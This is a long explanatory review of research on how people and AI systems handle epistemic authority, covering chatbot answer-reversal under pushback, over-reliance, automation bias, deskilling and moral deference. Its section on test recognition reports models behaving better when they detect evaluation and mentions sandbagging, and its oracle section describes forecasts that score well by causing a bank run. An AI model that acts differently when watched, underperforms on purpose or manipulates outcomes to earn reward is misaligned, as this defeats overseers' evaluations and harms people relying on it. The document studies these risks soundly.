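People who doubt an answer often push back to see whether the chatbot stands by it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. Changing an answer can also improve it. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues disputed three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models gave way in 58% of cases, and about three-quarters of those changes led to a correct answer.

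Alnasser and colleagues studied 14 models in exchanges where a user asked a question, the model answered, a scripted user objected, and the model replied. The objections ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false" and offered no evidence. Across 32,340 replies, the models kept their original claim in 65%, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15%, and replaced it with another claim in fewer than 2%. Models differed widely. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

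The models sounded much more accommodating than they were. They validated the user, for example by apologising or agreeing that the user had a point, in 85% of replies. About a third of replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of these apologetic replies kept the original claim. A user could easily mistake "You're right, I apologise" for a correction and not notice that the answer hasn't changed.

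About 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct, so a model that abandoned one of these answers was usually making a mistake. Advice has no comparable measure of correctness. The models referred the user to someone else, such as a doctor or lawyer, in 57% of replies on health advice and 49% on legal advice, which could be responsible in one case and evasive in another. The replies were also classified imprecisely, since two human annotators agreed only moderately on whether a model had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. Still, a scripted objection contains no new evidence, so a model's reaction to one is poor evidence about whether its answer was right. The user will learn more by giving the chatbot a specific reason for her doubt and checking its response.

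### When a model recognises a test

Most of what researchers know about language models comes from tests, which are a fair guide to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models can tell the two apart, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 collections, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished them with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

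Two sets of experiments from 2025 suggest that recognising a test affects how a model behaves. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that models took fewer forbidden secret actions when they treated the situation as a test in their written reasoning. Anthropic's researchers suppressed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests, and the model misbehaved more in some tests.

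This can make a chatbot's track record misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot misleads users in 1% of conversations it classifies as tests and 10% of those it classifies as real, and that it correctly classifies 80% of tests and 80% of real conversations. Testers will measure a rate of 2.8%, but real users will experience 8.2%. Running more tests will only give a more precise estimate of the 2.8%.

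Test recognition undermines some claims about a model more than others. A high score on hard new problems still shows ability, because a model can't solve them merely by detecting that it is being tested. A low score is weaker evidence of inability, since a model could underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Scores for honesty or restraint are the most vulnerable, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. Evaluators can reduce the problem by examining real conversations, with users' permission, or by building tests that closely resemble them.

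### Forecasts that make themselves true

In AI safety theory, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Researchers proposed this restriction so that people could benefit from a very capable system without letting it act in the world. But people act on its answers, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy can score better by giving answers that change what happens.

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month if its depositors stay calm, and everyone trusts an oracle's forecasts. If the oracle forecasts a 5% chance of failure, depositors stay calm and the forecast is right. If it forecasts 99%, they rush to withdraw their money, the chance of failure rises to 99%, and the forecast is right again. A calibrated forecast p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), where lower is better. The score is 0.0475 for the first forecast and 0.0099 for the second, so the oracle scores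 better by causing the bank run. Its record would look excellent, much as the self-fulfilling tumour model's did.

Training that rewards good scores could favour forecasts of a bank failure that help cause the failure, even if the oracle has no such goal and nobody intended this. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, shows that when forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score may not match what the forecaster believes will happen.

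The bank run is a thought experiment, and the oracle's incentive to influence events depends on how it learns. A program trained only on records of past events, as some AI forecasters are, gains nothing by influencing events, because those in its training data happened before it made any forecasts. The incentive appears when developers reward a system for how its published forecasts turn out, and it becomes dangerous if the system is good at predicting how people will respond to them.

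### Armstrong's counterfactual oracle

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, proposed a way to remove this incentive. He and Xavier O'Rorke describe the counterfactual oracle in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). The oracle writes an answer, and a random device then decides whether anyone will see it. Usually people read the answer, and the oracle receives the same reward whether or not it is accurate. Occasionally, the device hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system stores it, compares it with what later happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Leaving out the fixed reward, this gives

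reward = E × S(answer, outcome),

where E is 1 if the device hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and S measures accuracy. Only unread answers affect the reward, so the best strategy is to forecast what will happen if nobody reads the answer. For the bank, that forecast is 5%.

This protection slows learning because the oracle gets feedback only on answers the device hides from users. If the device hides one answer in 100, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. Hiding more of them speeds up learning but leaves more users without an answer. The method also requires questions whose outcomes an automatic system can check, preferably soon.

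The oracle's answers also describe what would happen if nobody read them. Suppose it gives a dam a 60% chance of failing, and engineers who read this repair the dam. The forecast was useful, although the dam is now much safer than it implied. But the oracle can't forecast how people will respond to its answer, or whether the resulting repairs will be enough, so people would still need other evidence about the effects of their options.

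The design also works only if the oracle cannot predict or influence the device and nobody looks at a hidden answer before the outcome is known. If several oracles answer the same question, the device must hide all their answers together, because people could otherwise act on the visible ones and make a shared forecast come true. Even then, the design removes one reason to manipulate people but doesn't ensure that the oracle is accurate or that training produces a system that pursues only this reward.

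### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would treat what people write as evidence to explain. If an analyst calls a bank safe, for example, the bank may be safe, or the analyst may only want to reassure investors. Training a model to imitate what people write, or to please them, does less to make it distinguish these possibilities.

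The system would also weigh several theories instead of relying on the most likely one. Suppose one theory has a 60% chance of being right and implies that a chemical process has a 1% risk of explosion, while a rival theory has a 40% chance and implies a 30% risk. The process looks safe under the most likely theory, but the average risk, weighted by each theory's probability, is 12.6%. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such estimates to supervise other AI systems. If an AI agent proposed an action whose estimated risk of harm exceeded a limit set by people, the Scientist AI would block it.

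One objection is that people could easily turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out its answers. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build agents, which can complete tasks for customers. Using the Scientist AI to supervise agents partly answers this point, but only if companies let it block some of their agents' actions.

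No computer can evaluate every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the calculation, and its approximations might be worst in unfamiliar situations. If none of the theories it averages is close to the truth, the result could be a precise but misleading estimate of the risk.

Aiming for accuracy also does not always determine which forecast to publish. In the bank example, a forecast of either 5% or 99% would come true if published, so the choice between them depends on which outcome people should want.

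## What happens to people's judgement when they rely on the answers?

Even an accurate, well-calibrated system helps only if people use its answers well. They may accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have questioned, or reject a right one. Over the years, they may also lose the skills they need to tell the difference.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on what people do when an AI system offers them an answer that is usually wrong. The researchers asked a total of 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that people seldom write about online, so the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash,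 got them wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored copies of its answers. In the repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so guessing made sense only if they were at least 50% sure. The table gives the results of the last two experiments, in which the researchers reminded people of the payment at every question.

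| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer on request, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI answer on request, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI answer shown automatically, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, the share of questions people got right fell to 11% or less when they had the AI. It would have stayed at about 27% if the AI had only led them to guess where they would otherwise have said nothing, so some people must have given up answers that were right or that they could have worked out. Unpaid participants also felt surer with AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, their average rating was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

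Payment helped somewhat. People asked for the AI's answer less often and got more questions right, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. Based on the figures in the second row, someone with AI would lose about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for someone without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But a participant who had found chatbots reliable on other subjects had some reason to expect a good answer here, and nothing in the procedure they describe would have shown her otherwise. One would also expect anyone who has just received an answer from a trusted source to say "I don't know" less often. The more worrying result is that the group whose confidence averaged 76 got only about 10% of the questions right.

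The design also can't show whether ordinary use of AI makes people more or less accurate overall, because the researchers picked questions that the model would get wrong. When they tried three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right about the others. If a system is usually right, someone who replaces "I don't know" with its answer will usually benefit. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether such a system would reduce people's "I don't know" answers by as much.

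### Following right and wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 participants puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

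In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, although they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

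Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They infer the lack of scrutiny from the answers people gave, so someone who read a wrong explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same in the data. The 79.8% also overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

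These figures also allow a rough estimate of the net effect, which the film experiments couldn't give. If people respond to right and wrong answers as they did here, and the chatbot is right a fraction a of the time, their accuracy is 31.5 + 39.5a percent. That is higher than the 45.8% they scored alone whenever a is above about 0.36. A chatbot that was right half the time would still have raised average accuracy to about 51%. With one that was right 90% of the time, people would have solved 67% of the puzzles, much better than they did alone but much worse than the chatbot. In real use, a system's errors tend to fall on hard questions, so the break-even point may be different.

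In another experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without payment or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were more selective about when to trust it. But they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% of the puzzles they did without it. Because they got both payment and feedback, the experiment doesn't show whether one or both helped.

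### When people ignore good algorithms

Before chatbots, psychologists worried more that people would ignore good advice from machines. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to use admissions data to forecast, for example, how well business students would do. Participants then chose whether to bet on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also seen that its errors were smaller than their own. The researchers named this algorithm aversion. People seemed to forgive a person more readily than a program for the same mistake.

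In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite effect and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants estimated things like a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their estimates. They moved further towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the advice little weight, which made them less accurate.

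These results differ partly because Dietvorst and his colleagues showed participants the model's errors, whereas Logg's team gave participants advice without showing them how accurate it had been. People also rely more on their own judgement when they are confident in it, as experts usually are. In a later study by Dietvorst's team, people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

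A chatbot's user seldom sees its errors. If a woman leaves her job on its advice, she will never find out how things would have gone had she stayed, so even bad advice may not reduce her trust. She also has no forecast of her own to prefer. The caseworkers who ignored a tool for choosing employment programmes, by contrast, had professional experience and their own view of each client. Both groups can misjudge how much to rely on a system, and urging everyone to trust AI less would worsen the caseworkers' mistake of relying on it too little.

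### Does a human check help?

Organisations often respond to worries about AI errors by having a person make the final decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI each did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then decided.

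On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and others, in which people got the same kind of AI help on different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong.

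As with Meehl's broken legs, overruling the system helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. Let s be the share of cases the system gets right, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and w the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrules. Together they do better than the system alone only if

c / w > s / (1 − s).

If a system is right 73% of the time, a person who reviews its answers must be at least 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one to improve on its accuracy. At 90% the ratio is 9, and at 99% it is 99. Suppose a reviewer catches half the errors of a system that is right in 90 of 100 cases, but also overrules a tenth of its right answers. She fixes five cases and spoils nine, so accuracy falls to 86%. The reviewer and system together do better than either alone only if she fixes more answers than she spoils and the result is also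 more accurate than her own unaided judgement. As systems improve, a reviewer whose skill stays the same is increasingly likely to lower their accuracy.

An organisation may still want a human decision-maker for other reasons, such as giving people someone to appeal to. It can also assign people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Only three of the 106 experiments did this, and their average gain over the better of the two working alone (0.22) was too uncertain to show a benefit. In a larger trial of breast screening in Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues used a program to assign each scan to one radiologist or two and to mark suspicious areas. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women this way, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and had 44% fewer readings to do. The trial didn't test the program alone, so it doesn't show that the combination did better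 than the program would have by itself.

The type of task matters too. When people chose between fixed options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (effect size −0.27). They seemed to do better when people created something, such as a text or image (0.19), but that gain was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues only included experiments published by June 2023, so few can have involved people working with today's chatbots.

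### Learning when to trust

The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's results. A typical study gave people 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included any condition with such feedback.

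Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people an explanation of the AI's answer made no significant difference. Berger and colleagues found that this average combined two different patterns. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by about 0.30, though the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study in the collection varied only feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. The result is still plausible, because people can't tell from an explanation how often similar explanations have accompanied right answers.

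Many chatbots now display a summary of their reasoning. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this resembles a person thinking, and so encourages people to treat the system as a capable mind they can defer to. They recommend that users stop asking models to give reasons for their answers. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't claim that displayed reasoning always increases deference. The recommendation seems too broad, because users can check some reasons themselves, but it has some merit for questions where users will never get feedback.

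### Doctors with faulty advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it's wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't report one.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller but still large for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%. Real systems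 may make fewer errors than this invented one, and a radiologist in a clinic has more at stake.

Training in AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who had taken a course on using AI worked through six written cases with a language model's recommendations. One group received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their diagnostic accuracy was about 73%, compared with 85% for doctors given error-free recommendations. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm from the errors, not the model's overall effect.

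*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means they scrutinise the system least when they have the least independent evidence that it is right.

Doctors can also gain little from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to a language model for difficult written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial with the same kind of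 model found a modest improvement. The result may therefore depend on the task and on how doctors use the model.

Written cases leave out much of what happens in a clinic. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025. Some clinical officers had a language model built into their record system and others didn't. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no sign that the model harmed patients. If clinical officers were often following dangerous advice, some harm should have shown up, but failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a small effect in either direction.

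### The public with medical chatbots

When members of the public use a chatbot, they also have to describe the problem to it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had to use one of three language models, while the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

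When the models were given the full scenarios directly, their answers included at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those using one. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of what kind of care to seek, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

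Information seems to have been lost at two points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. Users then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested about 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that users listed afterwards, 39% were relevant, so they did barely better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

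The comparison favours the models working alone, because they received a complete description written by doctors, which no patient would have. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, the models' performance on exam questions and in conversations with simulated patients did not predict how Bean and colleagues' participants would do. A chatbot's score on a medical exam is therefore weak evidence of how well it will help a worried person who describes only some of her symptoms.

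### Losing skills

People who rely on a system for a long time may get worse at the task themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI program for spotting adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the program was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

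Shaw and Nave cite the study as evidence that deferring to AI can erode a doctor's own performance. That is a reasonable worry, but a comparison of two periods can't establish it. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have differed too. Something else may have changed, because even with the program doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it arrived. Randomised trials have generally found that such programs raise detection. Either the doctors' skills had declined so much that the program couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

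Three months is also too short to show whether a loss would last. A doctor used to a program that highlights suspicious spots may search less carefully at first without it, then recover the habit of careful searching within weeks. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the program, then test both groups unaided more than once.

In a randomised experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than those with only their books and notes, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without the chatbot. Another version gave hints instead of answers, so students still had to solve the problems themselves. It raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the loss in the exam.

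These students had failed to learn something, which is different from an expert forgetting it. Experts may also lose some skills faster than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots who normally flew with a high level of automation. Their hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking skills that people need to supervise a machine, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed.

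Losing a skill is sometimes acceptable. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division, because calculators are reliable and easy to find. But if a person's job is to catch the system's errors, losing the skill makes them worse at that job. In the algebra above, c falls, and the organisation may not notice as long as the system is usually right.

### Illusions of understanding

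People can also overestimate what they know. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett identify four roles that scientists hope AI will fill. As an "oracle", AI would search and summarise the literature. As a "surrogate", it would stand in for data that are hard to collect, for example by simulating people who answer surveys. As a "quant", it would analyse datasets too large for people, and as an "arbiter", it would judge papers and grant applications.

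Messeri and Crockett argue that all four could lead scientists to believe that they understand more than they do. A scientist whose model predicts protein shapes very well may think that she can explain why proteins fold as they do, which Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of explanatory depth. Researchers have an illusion of exploratory breadth when they think they are considering every hypothesis worth testing but are considering only those that suit AI tools. For example, a psychology laboratory that replaces its volunteers with simulated ones may stop asking about behaviour that can't be simulated in text. Scientists may also have an illusion of objectivity, in which they see AI as having no point of view, or every point of view, although its data and design reflect particular people's choices.

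Their paper is an argument about risks and doesn't measure how many scientists have these illusions. Related experiments make the first one credible. Marcoccia and colleagues mention a 2015 study in which Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. The rise in confidence in the film experiments looks similar. People seem to find it hard to separate what they know from what they can easily look up.

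A scientist can use an opaque model such as AlphaFold2 without falling for the illusion, as long as she knows she can't explain its predictions. The danger is that researchers will stop looking for explanations because the predictions are already good.

### Do people's judgements become more alike?

When many people consult the same few systems, they may end up with the same ideas. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with the option of getting ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories were more similar to each other than the stories written without AI ideas.

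The way developers train a model may affect how similar its users' writing becomes. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He compared essays that people wrote without AI, with a model that had only learned to predict text, and with a related model trained on human feedback. Only the essays written with the feedback-trained model were more alike than those written without AI. Training on human feedback may push a model towards replies that most people like, so that its users receive similar suggestions.

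The largest study of AI use in research, by Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026), examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower. The researchers suggest that AI draws scientists towards areas with plenty of data. Most of these papers used AI to analyse data, and many came out before chatbots existed, so the narrowing doesn't show that scientists are taking their opinions from the same language models. It may also reflect ambitious scientists choosing both AI and popular topics.

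Agreement is welcome when people converge on the truth, as when a chatbot persuades a thousand people to stop believing a medical myth. The harm comes from shared mistakes, and even different models share mistakes to a surprising degree. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects a good applicant 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same program with that error rate, the chance is 20%. Real employers share many prejudices, so the actual difference is smaller, but an applicant whom one employer misjudges usually still has some chance with the next.

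Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that employers can lose as well. In their model, two firms can each use their own recruiters or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, they can hire worse people on average than if both had used their recruiters, because they lose the benefit of two independent opinions about the candidates. Neither firm would discover this by comparing the algorithm's accuracy with its recruiters'.

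## Can a system settle questions of value?

An employer that wants to hire good people makes a mistake by its own standards when it turns down a good applicant. But some questions have no agreed standard. Two people can know the same facts about a job, a patient or a quarrel and still disagree about what to do, because they care about different things.

David Hume, who also posed the problem of induction, remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how things ought to be. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, and it has complete records of everyone who has considered leaving a similar one. If most of them stayed and were glad of it, the records are good evidence that she would be glad too. To conclude that she ought to stay, she would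 also have to assume that being glad matters more than, say, her promise to join a friend's new business, and no record of what other people did can establish that.

Records of people's moral opinions also can't settle which opinions are right. In many past societies most people accepted slavery, and a program that predicted their opinions perfectly would have labelled it acceptable.

Some philosophers think we can derive an "ought" from facts alone. John Searle argued in 1964 that if someone has promised to pay five dollars, it follows that she ought to pay. Critics reply that he relied on an unstated premise, that people ought to keep their promises. Others hold that moral facts are facts about something like human well-being, which researchers could in principle measure. But they have to argue for that view, because data on what people chose or preferred would not establish it.

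### One prediction, two decisions

Medicine has a formula that separates the factual part of a decision from the part that depends on values. In the 1970s, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it when no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* describes this threshold as the probability at which treating and not treating have the same expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances.

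Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, b the benefit of treating someone who has it, and c the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

p × b > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (b + c).

Suppose a well-calibrated program estimates a 20% chance that a patient has a disease. Someone who thinks the benefit of treatment is nine times as important as the harm should choose treatment, because her threshold is a probability of 1/10. Someone who thinks they are equally important should refuse it, because his threshold is 1/2. If 100 such patients were all treated, the 20 with the disease would benefit and the 80 without it would be harmed. She would count 180 units of benefit against 80 of harm, while he would count 20 against 80. They agree about the prediction but disagree about how to weigh benefit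 against harm, and a more accurate program would not settle that disagreement.

Some of what goes into b and c is factual. Trials can show how often a drug cures people and how often it damages their hearing, but not how many cases of deafness are as bad as one death. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold varies with how individual clinicians and informed patients weigh risks and benefits, and that researchers have not agreed on the best way to determine it.

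A program that displays "treat" instead of "20%" has a threshold built in, and anyone who knows the threshold can work out the values behind it. If the program recommends treatment whenever the probability is above 5%, its threshold implies that the benefit of treating a patient who needs it is 19 times the harm of treating one who doesn't, whether or not its developers discussed this. They could try to learn the ratio from doctors' past decisions. But if doctors treated everyone above 5% because they feared lawsuits, the program would use a ratio that reflects that fear for every patient.

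### Could a machine be a moral expert?

Perhaps a system could be good at judging values as well as facts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program designed to give doctors ethical advice. A medical ethicist considered cases such as a patient refusing treatment, rated how strongly each possible response bore on four duties (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice), and said which response was right. The program then searched for a rule that fitted all her verdicts and applied it to new cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what one ethicist would say. Her verdict stood in for the right answer, much as cost stood in for illness in the health-cost algorithm.

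Even if the ethicist were always right, some philosophers would object to simply taking her word. In 2009, Alison Hills described a woman named Eleanor who enjoys meat but begins to wonder whether eating it is wrong. A reliable friend tells her that it is, and Eleanor believes her friend. Many people find this odd, though they wouldn't find it odd if she took the friend's word about a train time. Forming a moral belief in this way is called moral deference.

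Hills explains that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why. She couldn't justify her view to anyone else or work out whether it applies to fish. If she gives up meat, she won't be responding to the reasons that make eating it wrong. Someone who asks for a train time, by contrast, usually needs only the answer. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes a related point about AI from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks AI can more easily help people act as if they had some special form of intelligence than improve their thinking.

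Another explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify. Sarah McGrath has pointed out that people can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but have no comparable independent check on someone's moral judgements.

Defenders of moral deference reply that people defer all the time, often for good reasons. Paulina Sliwa argues that someone who knows she is biased, or too upset to think clearly, does well to ask a friend what is fair. Sliwa thinks Eleanor's case seems odd because of its details, not because moral advice is a bad source of belief. Karen Jones describes a man who is poor at recognising sexism and must decide whether to trust his female housemates, who are better at it. If he insisted on seeing the sexism for himself before believing them, he would keep making mistakes that hurt them.

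David Enoch makes this an argument about risk. Suppose a man has supported several wars that he later decided were unjust, and a friend opposed each of them at the time. If he trusts his own judgement about another war because he wants to understand the issue himself, he increases the risk of supporting something terrible, and other people will suffer for it. Enoch concludes that he ought to defer to his friend. This seems right when the stakes for others are high, and it is compatible with Hills's point, since the man can act on his friend's verdict today and keep trying to understand it.

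But Enoch's argument applies only if the man has good reason to think that his friend's moral judgement is better than his own. He has known the friend for years and can look back on what each of them said. To apply the argument to a chatbot, a user would need similar evidence about its moral judgement.

### What readers' ratings show

The evidence people cite most often comes from experiments in which readers rate moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 US adults explanations of why certain actions were right or wrong, written by GPT-4 or university students. Participants rated GPT-4's explanations more highly without knowing who had written them. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to GPT-4's writing style.

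Later experiments used a tougher comparison, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

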